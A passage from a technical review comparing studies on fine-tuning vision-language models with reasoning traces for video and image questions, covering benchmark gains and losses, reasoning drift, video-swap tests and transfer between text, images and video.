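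Some of the apparent loss also comes from reasoning at test time. When Chen and colleagues asked the untrained model to reason, its Video-MME score fell by 4.6 points. The trace-trained model scored higher than the untrained model with reasoning on Video-MME, LongVideoBench and MixVidQA, but lower on the other three benchmarks.

Some errors may have come from how Chen and colleagues made their traces. For each question, a vision-language model that had the video and the correct answer wrote a caption. QwQ, a text-only reasoning model, then wrote the reasoning from the caption and question. A third model corrected mistakes and replaced phrases such as "video caption" with "video". The student model therefore learned to reason about videos by imitating a model that had only read captions of them.

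After this training and RL, the model wrote that a black screen in a video less than three minutes long had lasted an hour. In a cooking video, it wrote that the footage "mentions" chicken and other ingredients, although the pot contained only chicken and water. "Mentions" is a natural word for describing a caption, so the model may have picked up this habit from QwQ's traces.

### Traces that raised accuracy

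The best evidence for traces comes from panoramic videos, which record every direction around the camera at once, so a model has to work out where to look as well as when. In *Think in 360°*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 13,465 questions, one with answers alone and one with traces. They tested both on 1,000 four-option questions about other videos.

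| Type of question | Untrained | Trained on answers | Trained on traces | Gain from traces (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance and detail | 55.4% | 55.0% | 57.2% | +2.2 |
| Space and viewpoint | 36.6% | 41.1% | 45.0% | +3.9 |
| Actions and states | 42.5% | 45.5% | 57.1% | +11.6 |
| Motion and identity | 35.4% | 36.0% | 45.1% | +9.1 |
| Timing and order of events | 27.0% | 37.8% | 44.6% | +6.8 |
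| All questions | 43.2% | 45.6% | 51.8% | +6.2 |

Training on traces helped most when the model had to follow actions or people and least when it had to recognise what something looked like. The gain on timing is less certain because it amounts to five more correct answers on only about 74 questions.

Lu and colleagues made their traces only from a model's successful searches through videos. The model explored each video by choosing a time and a direction, looking at that view and then choosing again. It got up to four attempts at each question and, if those failed, up to four more with written descriptions of the evidence. Another model condensed the successful searches into short traces, and a final check compared each visual statement with what the first model had seen at that time and in that direction. Fewer than half of the about 32,000 draft questions made it into the training data.

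After a further stage of training, the model typically wrote traces that read like a record of observations. When asked which way a man in a grey hoodie ends up walking, it wrote that he had his back to the camera at around 51 seconds, kept turning until about 57 seconds and then moved towards the stairs on the left.

Frame numbers can serve the same purpose as these times. In *Chain-of-Frames*, Ghazanfari, Croce and colleagues (2025) built 164,186 examples with traces that cite frames by number. For about 104,000 of them, a small language model wrote the question, trace and answer from captions of real videos, without seeing the videos. The rest concern computer-generated scenes of moving objects. The exact position of every object in these scenes was recorded, so the researchers could fill in templates such as "A collision happens in Frame 12 between the red cube and the blue sphere".

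They trained three copies of InternVL2.5-4B on these examples. One was trained on the answers alone, one on the full traces, and one on plain traces, in which a generic phrase such as "in the video" replaced each frame number. The tests included VSI-Bench, which has questions about distances, sizes and directions in indoor videos, and VidHal and EventHallusion, which test whether models invent events.

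| Training and prompt | VSI-Bench | Video-MME | MVBench | VidHal | EventHallusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct | 31.8 | 54.9 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 62.5 | 58.8 |
| None, with reasoning | 33.5 | 54.7 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 60.8 |
| Answers, direct | 31.8 | 55.4 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 63.1 | 58.8 |
| Plain traces, direct | 31.1 | 52.6 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| Plain traces, with reasoning | 34.3 | 58.6 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 53.1 | 59.5 |
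| Traces with frame numbers, with reasoning | 36.9 | 59.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 | 71.2 | 64.6 |

Training on plain traces beat answer-only training by 2.5 to 4.3 points on four benchmarks but fell 10 points behind on EventHallusion, so its average lead was only 0.7 points. Training on traces with frame numbers beat answer-only training on all five benchmarks, by an average of 5.8 points.

Ghazanfari and colleagues report a larger lead in their main comparison because they compare against the answer-only model's average score when it reasons, 56.3. That model was fine-tuned only to answer directly, so its direct scores are the fairer baseline. Some benchmarks also overlap with the training material. Five MVBench tasks draw partly on the test portion of the collection that supplied the computer-generated training videos, and VidHal includes videos from MVBench. The 4.3-point gain on Video-MME is therefore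 better evidence than the gains on those two benchmarks.

In *Video-CoT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B to locate and describe events. Many of their scores measure overlap, which is the part that the prediction and the correct answer share divided by everything that either covers. If an event lasts from second 15 to second 25 and a model answers 10 to 20, the two share 5 of the 15 seconds they cover, for a score of 33.

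| Task | Untrained | Trained on answers | Trained on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find when an event happens (overlap in time) | 4.4 | 8.3 | 19.7 |
| Describe a video (text similarity) | 4.6 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Name a spatial relationship (exact match) | 10.0 | 14.1 | 16.9 |
| Describe a given interval (text similarity) | 14.8 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| Find an object (overlap in area) | 10.3 | 14.2 | 17.0 |
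| Follow an object (overlap in time) | 8.5 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| Follow an object (overlap in area) | 5.7 | 8.1 | 9.2 |

The model trained on traces did better on every measure except describing a given interval. But Zhang and colleagues had 192,000 question–answer pairs and only 23,000 examples with traces, and it is unclear whether both models trained on the same questions. They also filtered the traces by the quality of their answers and introduced longer traces gradually during training. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gains.

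### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that no single explanation fits all of them.

| Study | Base model | Source of the traces | Traces compared with answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video-R1 data | No comparison on the same data |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | For questions, a text model working from captions | Worse, on different data |
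| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Successful searches of the video, with each visual statement checked | 6.2 points better, on the same questions |
| Ghazanfari and colleagues | InternVL2.5-4B | Captions and templates | 0.7 points better without frame numbers, 5.8 with them, on the same questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | A larger vision-language model, with poor answers removed | Better on six of seven measures, possibly on different data |

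Trace quality probably matters. Lu and colleagues checked their traces most thoroughly and got the largest gain on matched questions. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of real and computer-generated material. The computer-generated examples, whose traces came directly from exact records, worked better on most benchmarks. Those examples also used different questions, mostly about counting, order and distance, so accuracy may not be the only reason. The writer of a trace doesn't necessarily need to see the video. Chen and colleagues used text models working from captions, as did Ghazanfari and colleagues, but the two groups got opposite results.

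The evidence is most direct for frame numbers, because Ghazanfari and colleagues changed little else. A frame number ties a statement to a particular image, which could make it easier for the model to look for evidence there. It also adds information that the reasoning may need. If the question is which of three objects appears first, a trace can list the frame in which each one enters. Without the numbers, the trace shows only that all three appear, so the order no longer follows from it. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on complete reasoning, whatever form it takes.

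The model must also be able to use the frame numbers in the trace. InternVL2.5 receives a text label such as "Frame-1" before each image, so a number in the trace matches one in the prompt. Ghazanfari and colleagues consider how to adapt the method to models that vary their frame rate, such as Qwen2.5-VL, an open question.

The type of task explains part of the pattern. In the panoramic study, traces added 11.6 points on actions but only 2.2 on appearance, and Zhang and colleagues found their largest gain in locating events. But Chen and colleagues' traces lowered accuracy on NExT-QA, which is also about causes and the order of events. Training on questions similar to the test questions may have mattered more. Lu and colleagues designed their training questions around the skills they tested, and Zhang and colleagues built their training and test sets in the same way. Liu and colleagues, by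 contrast, measured the effect of the Video-R1 traces on general benchmarks.

The strength of the base model is a weaker explanation. A strong model might have less to gain and more to lose from imitating a mediocre teacher, and Zhang and colleagues started from a weak one with plenty of room to improve. Its score at locating events rose from 4.4 to 19.7 after trace fine-tuning, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter version without fine-tuning (20.0). But Qwen3.5-9B, which is newer than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained a lot from good traces. The 3- and 4-billion-parameter models also gained, which counts against the idea that traces did harm simply because a 7-billion-parameter model couldn't handle them.

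Whether a model beats its base model can depend on how many frames they see. Chen and colleagues found that Video-R1 scored 53.3% on Video-MME with 16 frames per video, compared with 50.3% for its base model. Liu and colleagues found that with up to 256 frames, Video-R1 scored 64.3% and its base model 66.0%. Guessing well about what it missed may help a model more when it sees few frames, but other differences between the two evaluations could also explain the reversal.

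### Reasoning before answering

Models trained to reason about videos often do as well or better when they answer directly. Liu and colleagues tested Video-R1 and two RL-trained models, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1, with and without reasoning. The table shows how many points each model's score changed when it reasoned first. Charades-STA tests whether a model can identify when an event happens, and the other benchmarks are sets of questions.

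| Model | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −7.1 |
| Time-R1 | −2.1 | −1.7 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| VideoChat-R1 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −0.2 | +3.4 | +1.4 |

Reasoning helped all three models only on VideoMMMU. Liu and colleagues found that the questions the models got right only by reasoning were mostly about mathematics and physics, such as those based on recorded lessons with derivations on a blackboard. For questions about what someone is doing or what an object looks like, the models tended to describe the video at length and then give the same answer they gave without reasoning. Video-R1 wrote an average of 386 tokens with reasoning and 18 without it.

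*When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested Video-R1 and the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on ten benchmarks and found a similar pattern. Reasoning often lowered accuracy, especially on benchmarks that mainly test perception, such as Video-MME. Among the 20 tasks in MVBench, it helped with counting movements and actions but hurt on simple judgements such as spotting a change of scene. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, also answered a considerable share of questions better without reasoning.

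The researchers call the problem "visual thinking drift". A model misdescribes something early in its trace, and everything it writes afterwards builds on the mistake. For instance, a model asked what a person will do next may reason from an earlier event and overlook a more recent one. If each step is wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the chance that a trace of T steps contains no errors is

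$$(1-\varepsilon)^T \approx 1 - T\varepsilon \quad \text{for small } T\varepsilon.$$

If each step has a 2% chance of error, a ten-step trace has about an 82% chance of having no errors, and a 50-step trace about 36%. This calculation assumes that a model never corrects a mistake and that every mistake matters, but models sometimes correct themselves and many errors don't affect the answer.

Luo and colleagues add that a model relies more on its own text and less on the video as the trace gets longer. They also attribute this drift to training that doesn't supervise the tokens of the trace. That can't fully explain the drift in Video-R1, whose developers fine-tuned it on 165,000 examples with traces. Supervision may still help if the traces are more accurate, as the panoramic results suggest.

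### Replacing the video

A model could also fail to benefit from reasoning because it writes much the same trace whatever the video contains. In *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026) tested this on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, without training either on video traces. They asked each model for at least five numbered steps, each citing a frame, followed by an answer.

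For 120 questions with the larger model and 180 with the smaller one, they replaced the video with another from the same task category and compared the traces from before and after the change. They divided the number of distinct words that appeared in both traces by the number that appeared in either, leaving out frequently used words. If two traces have 50 distinct words each and share 12, the score is 12 ÷ 88, or about 0.14. The average was 0.14 for the larger model and 0.12 for the smaller one, so most of the words in the traces changed.

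In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model was asked what two Spider-Men were doing. With the original video, it described them pouring and holding cups of tea and chose "Drinking tea". With a video of a baseball game instead, it wrote that the clip showed baseball and that none of the options applied.

The answer changed in 67.2% of cases for the larger model and 59.9% for the smaller one. These figures come from a lenient program that takes the last A, B, C or D in the text as the answer, so a refusal ending in "none of the options A, B, C, or D" counts as an answer of D. Under stricter rules, 63 of the larger model's 120 responses to the replacement videos contained no answer. Among the 49 questions that it clearly answered both times, 63.3% of the answers changed. The stricter figure for the smaller model was 59.4%.

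Fan and colleagues also degraded the original video in three ways and recorded how often the answer changed.

| Video | 32B accuracy | 32B answers changed | 7B accuracy | 7B answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | – | 60.4% | – |
| Frames in random order | 57.3% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 26.4% |
| One frame repeated | 45.8% | 54.2% | 43.1% | 52.8% |
| Black frames | 40.6% | 60.4% | 36.8% | 61.8% |

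Shuffling the frames changed more than a quarter of the answers but lowered accuracy by only one or two points. Many answers are therefore unstable, and a changed answer doesn't always mean the model has lost the evidence it needed. But accuracy fell sharply when the models were given a single frame or black frames, which shows that they do use the video.

### Accuracy with forced reasoning

Reasoning didn't make the answers more accurate, although the traces followed the video closely. Fan and colleagues compared direct answering with reasoning on 300 Video-MME questions for the larger model and 396 for the smaller one.

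| Model | Scoring | Direct | With reasoning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Lenient | 61.7% | 59.3% | −2.3 |
| 32B | Strict | 61.7% | 56.3% | −5.3 |
| 7B | Lenient | 59.1% | 53.3% | −5.8 |
| 7B | Strict | 59.1% | 51.8% | −7.3 |

Only the 7.3-point drop is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.012), and the researchers chose strict scoring as their main method after seeing the data. For the larger model, much of the drop under strict scoring comes from answers in the wrong format. On the 262 questions where that model gave a clear answer under every prompt, reasoning raised accuracy by 3 points, which was not significant.

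The models could also answer some questions without the video, scoring 42% and 37% where guessing would give 25%. On the questions each model got wrong without the video, reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered the smaller one's by 2.4 points. So the questions they could answer without the video don't seem to have hidden a large benefit from reasoning.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the smaller model makes mistakes in its intermediate steps and carries them through to the answer, but they didn't check this by classifying the errors.

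### Dependence on the video and on the trace

Replacing a video, like editing an image, can affect the answer directly or through the trace, so the swap test shows that the answer depends on the video but not whether it depends on the trace. In the Spider-Men example, the model would have refused to choose an option whether it relied on its sentence about baseball or on the images.

An experiment could test whether the model's answer depends on the video or the trace by keeping the original video and inserting a trace that the model had written for another one. The inserted trace would need to be plausible, since a model might ignore a trace about baseball when the video shows a tea party. It could come from a video of the same two characters eating cake. If the model still answered "Drinking tea", it would be relying on the images. If it switched to "Eating cakes", its answer would depend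 on the trace.

Fan and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect evidence about whether the trace affects the answer. In one condition, the models gave their answer first and then justified it in at least five steps, so the justification couldn't affect the answer. With lenient scoring, the smaller model scored 58.3% when it answered first and 53.3% when it reasoned first. The larger model also did better when it answered first. Writing the steps first seems to have changed some answers, mostly for the worse, although the two prompts may also have affected the models in other ways.

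Luo and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over 20 sampled responses to each question made reasoning considerably more accurate. Voting only helps if the answers differ. The video and question stayed the same, so the answers must have varied with the traces, or with random sampling of the final answer when the model was unsure.

The most useful figures on models trained on traces come from Ghazanfari and colleagues. Before training, InternVL2.5-4B scored about 55% on Video-MME with or without reasoning. After training on plain traces, it scored 58.6% with reasoning and 52.6% without, so reasoning changed at least 6% of its answers. Training lowered accuracy without reasoning by 2.3 points and raised accuracy with reasoning by 3.9, so worse direct answering explains only part of the gap. On EventHallusion, the trained model scored 9.4 points lower with reasoning than without. Training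 on traces appears to have given the reasoning more influence over the answers, which helped on Video-MME and hurt on EventHallusion. Because the researchers removed the whole trace, these results don't show whether the model used the trace's content or only benefited from the extra computation.

The content of the reasoning may matter very little when a question asks only when something happens in a video. Liu and colleagues used RL to train a model that gives an answer, reasons and then answers again. On VideoMMMU, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 58.7% between the two answers, but on Video-MME it stayed at 67.3%. When the model had to find when an event happened, every reported score was the same before and after the reasoning. The model was prompted to repeat its first answer if it believed that answer was correct. This would have discouraged changes, but the model had the same instruction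 on VideoMMMU and still improved.

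## Do the gains carry over between text, images and video?

Training on traces in one medium can raise accuracy in another, but usually by only a few points. A vision-language model that trains only on text gets slightly better at questions about images, and adding images to the training data seems to help with videos.

The gains could carry over in two ways. The same fine-tuning method might work in each medium separately, so that image traces help with images and video traces help with videos. Or training in one medium might improve results in another, which is called transfer. To test transfer, researchers have to leave the target medium out of the training data.

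### From text to images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of transfer from text in *X-REASONER*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could already read images, on about 114,000 text questions in mathematics, code and science, with traces generated by DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they trained another copy on answers alone. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and MMMU-Pro contains college-level questions with images.

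| Test | Direct, untrained | Direct, trained on answers | With reasoning, untrained | With reasoning, trained on traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (text) | 39.5% | 39.5% | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| MedQA (medical text) | 49.3% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 55.2% |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 34.6% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 40.4% |
| MMMU-Pro, health questions (images) | 28.1% | 30.2% | 34.3% | 37.9% |

On MMMU-Pro, training on traces added 2.1 points and training on answers added 1.4, or about 36 and 24 more correct answers out of 1,730 questions. The trace-trained model finished 4.4 points ahead of the answer-trained model, but the untrained model already scored 3.7 points higher when it reasoned. Liu and colleagues call the advantage of training on traces substantial in every setting, which is too strong for a difference of 0.7 points.

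The gains were larger when the training and test subjects matched. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on MedQA with step-by-step traces from QwQ-32B. Its accuracy with reasoning rose from 50.5% to 61.9% on MedQA and from 47.8% to 54.2% on the health questions in MMLU-Pro. Training on answers raised its accuracy when answering directly from 49.3% to 57.6% on MedQA and from 43.7% to 47.2% on the MMLU-Pro health questions.

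At first, about 17% of the trace-trained model's responses on these two tests never ended, because the model kept rechecking its work. The researchers fixed this by ending the reasoning with its closing marker once a trace reached a set length. Without this fix, the model scored 56.0% on MedQA, less than the answer-only model. If the fix changed only the endless responses, and all of those had counted as wrong, about a third of them became correct. In those cases the model could already answer when the researchers stopped it, though the answer might have come from either the trace or the question.

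Reinforcement learning (RL) on written mathematics problems worked about as well as fine-tuning on the general-domain traces. It raised MMMU-Pro accuracy to 40.6%, with responses averaging 232 words instead of 946. Trace fine-tuning followed by RL reached 42.5%. The gains again depended on the subject of the text. RL on mathematics raised accuracy on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, by 3.4 points, while RL on medical questions from MedQA raised it by 1.5. On questions about medical images, RL on MedQA added 1.8 points, compared with 1.0 for RL on mathematics.

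The improvement extends to questions that need the image. Liu and colleagues removed questions that the models consistently answered from the text alone. On the remaining questions in five image benchmarks, the model trained with both methods still beat the untrained one by 2.1 to 3.2 points.

These accuracy figures don't show that the answers depend on the traces. The training may also have improved the model's ability to answer directly, as it did in the answer-only copy.

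Transfer from text also seems to help more on questions that require reasoning. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained Gemma3-12B only on text and found clear gains on two image benchmarks that require reasoning, but little or no gain on a third that mostly tests factual knowledge. *VOLD* (2025), which combines RL with distillation from a text-only teacher, reports that the student's outputs must first resemble the teacher's for the transfer to succeed.

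### What text training can't supply

Training on text can improve how a model reasons about images and video, but it doesn't teach the model to recognize what they show. *Grounding in the Dark* (2026) trained a text-only language model to locate events in written sequences of up to 100 time steps. Video frames could later replace the written steps because an existing encoder represented images and text in a shared space.

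When the model was run directly on video, its predicted intervals overlapped with the correct ones by an average of only 4.99 out of 100 on Charades-STA and 11.12 on another benchmark. One obstacle is the "modality gap", which means that an image and its description have somewhat different representations even in the shared space. Adding a step to reduce the gap improved the results.

Training on text worked better for models that could already process video. In *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video* (2024), training on written questions about time and order improved these models' results on video benchmarks. The researchers concluded that the main bottleneck was the language model rather than the vision encoder. They also warned that their questions might be too easy to help stronger language models.

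Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result in the VideoAuto-R1 experiments, where RL on text alone lowered video scores. Adding images raised accuracy on video questions, and a mixture of text, images and videos worked best.

### Merging a text model into a vision model

Developers can also try to transfer reasoning by combining the parameters of two models. This is possible when a text reasoning model and a vision-language model both descend from the same base model. In the simplest method, each merged parameter is a weighted average of the two models' values:

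$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = \beta\,\phi_{\text{VL}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{reason}}.$$

With β at 1 the result is the original vision-language model, and with β at 0 its language part is the reasoning model.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, tried five methods of merging Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. All five lowered the average of six visual reasoning scores, from 44.7 to between 40.3 and 42.8. Merging worked somewhat better for a LLaVA model, which gained 0.8 to 2.0 points on three tests. This is probably because the two Qwen models' parameters had diverged much more during training, so mixing them damaged both sets of skills.

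The researchers' alternative, DRIFT, uses the text model to steer trace fine-tuning. They calculate the difference between the two models, Δ = φ<sub>reason</sub> − φ<sub>VL</sub>, and add it to the gradient g at each step:

$$\tilde{g} = g + \alpha\,\frac{1+\cos(g,\Delta)}{2}\,\lVert g\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

They set α to −1. Because training subtracts the gradient, this makes the added term pull the parameters towards the text model. The pull is strongest when the ordinary update would move the parameters directly away from that model, and disappears when the update already points towards it.

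Huang and colleagues trained on 4,000 image questions with traces, with and without this steering:

| Test | Untrained | Standard trace fine-tuning | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 67.9 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with images) | 41.4 | 42.0 | 43.9 |
| WeMath, strict scoring (mathematics with images) | 34.3 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 46.7 | 45.6 | 47.2 |
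| RealWorldQA (general perception) | 68.6 | 66.8 | 69.2 |
| MMStar (general perception) | 64.7 | 62.8 | 65.6 |

Standard trace fine-tuning raised the average of the six reasoning scores by only 0.4 points, and steering added another 2.6. Standard fine-tuning also lowered both perception scores in the table, while steering avoided the loss. A run that steered equally strongly in a random direction would show whether the gain comes from the text model's reasoning or from restraining the updates.

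Some transfer may not require fine-tuning. *L2V-CoT* (2025) describes a way to carry reasoning from a text model to a vision-language model by altering the second model's internal states while it runs.

### Between images and videos

A model trained only on images can often answer questions about videos by treating a video as a series of images. In *Video Finetuning Improves Reasoning Between Frames*, Yang, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked what further training on videos adds. They used 500 three-minute videos, filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, to compare image-only models with versions that had also trained on videos.

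The model described what each pair of neighbouring frames had in common, then suggested an event that might have happened between them. Another model shortened this to one sentence, such as "the person kicks the ball toward the house". The researchers inserted these written transitions between the frames and asked the question. In a further test, they kept the frames but used transitions from a different video.

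| Model | Frames | No transitions | With transitions | Transitions from another video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (images only) | 5 | 44.0% | 51.4% | 42.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 5 | 47.0% | 48.6% | 47.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (images only) | 10 | 49.2% | 55.4% | 45.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 10 | 49.0% | 51.4% | 45.4% |

Transitions helped the image-only model by 6 to 7 points and the video-trained one by about 2. A pair of InternVL models showed the same pattern. The image-only version gained 2.0 and 5.2 points, while the other changed by −2.2 and +3.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that video-trained models already work out much of what happens between frames without writing it down.

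Much of the benefit may come from describing the frames rather than linking them. When plain captions replaced the transitions, the image-only LLaVA model reached 48.2% with five frames and 54.6% with ten. With ten frames, captions gave it almost the whole gain.

Swapping the transitions comes close to an intervention test, since the video stays the same while the text changes. With five frames, the swap lowered the image-only model's score by 9.4 points and the video-trained model's by only 1.6. With ten frames, the drops were 10.4 and 6.0 points. Video training seems to have made the model rely less on the text. However, the transitions were part of the prompt, and the model wrote them before it saw the question. The training was also ordinary video fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show what training on traces would do.

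The evidence for transfer from video to still images is weaker. On I-RAVEN, a set of visual pattern puzzles, video training raised accuracy from 14.1% to 15.2% for InternVL and from 10.3% to 13.3% for LLaVA. These scores are all close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options, so the models had little ability that could transfer.

Models can also learn a good deal about time from images. *How Important are Videos for Training Video LLMs?* (2025) reports that image-trained models scored well above chance on a test of temporal reasoning. After fine-tuning on sequences of annotated images, they performed nearly as well as video-trained models, and occasionally better.

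Mixing images into the training data helped Video-R1, according to Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *VTI-CoT*. They compared it with a version trained without images, using 32 frames per video:

| Training data | MVBench | TempCompass | Video-MME | MMVU | LongVideoBench | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | 63.9 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 38.7 |
| Videos only | 63.2 | 71.8 | 57.2 | 62.7 | 53.4 | 35.6 |

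The average difference is 1.6 points. Leaving out the images also makes the training set much smaller, so the gain may come from having more examples rather than from the images themselves. The researchers ran the videos-only model themselves but seem to have taken the other scores from earlier publications, and differences in testing could affect a gap this small. *OneThinker* (2025), which trains one model on many image and video tasks, provides some support for the idea that image training helps with video, because removing image questions from its training data severely reduced accuracy on video questions.

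Training on image traces may also help with text and audio. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) used visual reasoning traces to train a model that also handles sound. Its score rose by 4.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, 3.0 on questions about music and 0.3 on questions about speech. But in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), RL on image questions lowered accuracy on written mathematics problems, including GSM8K.

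### One recipe for images and videos

In *Video-FLAIR*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2026) provide one of the best comparisons of a single recipe across images and video. They fine-tuned two models on about 131,000 examples from image and video datasets. Each example used one of three styles: a very short trace for simple perception, a concise chain of steps, or a longer trace comparing competing explanations. They then used RL to train the models to choose a style for each question. The rewards depended on the answer, the length of the trace and whether its claims matched the image or video.

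The table gives averages over six image benchmarks and five video benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Base model | Benchmarks | Untrained | Gain from SFT (points) | Further gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Images | 59.4 | +0.1 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Videos | 38.0 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Images | 61.5 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Videos | 46.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

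The recipe worked on both images and videos, but trace fine-tuning contributed little. Qwen3-VL's 0.8-point gain on images came almost entirely from EMMA, a set of math and science questions that require close study of an image. Kulkarni and Fazli used SFT mainly to teach the format of the three styles and had no answer-only comparison, so these figures may understate what traces can do. RL helped Qwen2.5-VL more on videos and Qwen3-VL more on images, so the results don't show that either medium is generally harder to improve.

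RL wasn't enough by itself either. When Qwen2.5-VL was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting, it wrote long traces for every question and scored lower than before this training on all three benchmarks tested. On Video-MMMU, for example, its score fell from 52.1% to 49.8%.

The researchers also forced the finished Qwen2.5-VL model to use a single style. Going from the shortest traces to the longest raised accuracy by 6.4 points on the image benchmark EMMA, 6.1 on Video-MMMU and only 1.4 on MMMU, a broad set of college-level image questions. The length of reasoning must therefore have changed at least 6% of answers on both EMMA and Video-MMMU. The gain on EMMA was much closer to the gain on the video benchmark than to the gain on MMMU. But changing the style doesn't test whether the model uses any particular statement in the trace.

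### Why images and videos might differ

Fine-tuning on traces has produced larger gains over answer-only training in some video studies than in the image studies, but it has also produced some large losses. The studies use different models, questions and teachers, so the medium may explain only part of the difference.

Perception errors are one likely cause. Reasoning can't recover something the model never saw, and a model that gets five frames from a three-minute video sees roughly one every 36 seconds. In *Video-Thinker* (2025), Video-R1 answered more questions correctly when the prompt included captions or pointed to the important part of the video. It could therefore reason from evidence that it had failed to find by itself. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) suggests that models also lose track of the frames as they write, and reduces the problem by repeating key frames.

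Models make perception errors on still images too, though videos may offer more opportunities for them. Kulkarni and Fazli found that Video-R1 scored 6.6 points lower than its base model on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model misreads images or answers from memory. OneThinker scored 17.5 points lower than its base model.

Putting frames into words also loses detail. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by pairing each step of their training traces with a frame from the video. This raised accuracy on six video benchmarks by just 0.3 to 0.5 points over text-only traces. Training on frames alone gave accuracy 0.8 to 2.6 points lower than training on the combined traces. The words seem to have contributed more than the pictures, so lost detail was probably not the main limit in this experiment. However, a model with only 7 billion parameters wrote the reasoning from captions, and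 better text might have made the pictures more useful.

Fan and colleagues found that some Video-MME answers are easy to guess without looking at the video, but this happens with images too. In the *X-REASONER* study, the models consistently answered 308 of 900 MMMU questions without the image. Guessing therefore doesn't explain why images and video would differ.

Weak teachers are a more plausible cause. A text teacher such as DeepSeek-R1 gets the whole question, while a text model that writes video traces often gets only captions. Even a teacher with full information makes mistakes. *Learning Transferable Temporal Primitives for Video Reasoning via Synthetic Videos* (2026) gave its teacher the video, the correct answer and an exact timeline of events, but still had a second model check every trace, allowed up to five rounds of correction and discarded traces that kept failing.

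*VideoKR* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the paper's own video data, with and without traces, and on the Video-R1 traces. Comparing the results gives some idea of how much the traces matter compared with the type of question.

| Training | General video benchmarks | Knowledge-heavy video benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 41.9 |
| VideoKR answers | 61.4 | 39.4 |
| VideoKR traces | 58.3 | 42.4 |
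| Video-R1 traces | 57.3 | 36.2 |

On the knowledge-heavy benchmarks, models fine-tuned on VideoKR's traces scored 3 points higher than those fine-tuned on its answers and 6 points higher than those fine-tuned on the Video-R1 traces. On the general benchmarks, they scored lower than the models fine-tuned on answers and only 1 point higher than those fine-tuned on the Video-R1 traces. Better traces, or more suitable questions, therefore helped mostly on tasks that required knowledge and several steps. Together with the differences between image benchmarks in the *Video-FLAIR* study, this suggests that the type of question matters more than whether it comes with an image or a video.

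### The missing intervention test

No published study appears to have run the same intervention test before and after trace fine-tuning on both images and videos, so it is not known whether training on traces makes answers depend on the reasoning more in one medium than in the other.

Such a study could start with one model that accepts both images and video, and a set of short video clips. For each clip, the researchers would write a question that a single frame can answer, such as how many cups are on a table after someone adds two more. The model would see either that frame or the whole clip, with the same question and answer options. A second set of questions, about the order of events, would test whether the results extend to questions that require the whole clip.

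The researchers would then train one copy of the model on answers and another on traces, using the same questions and the same mixture of images and videos. The traces for both media should come from the same teacher and pass the same checks. Otherwise, different results for images and videos might only reflect differences in trace quality.

To test whether answers depend on the traces, the researchers would keep the image or video fixed and give all three models, including the untrained one, the same edited traces. One edit would change an observation, such as "there are three cups" to "there are four cups". Another would change a calculation but not the observations. A model might ignore a false observation because the cups are visible, yet still follow a false calculation. In both cases, the researchers would remove the later steps so that the model couldn't correct the mistake before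 answering. They would also paraphrase the traces to measure how often answers change when the meaning stays the same.

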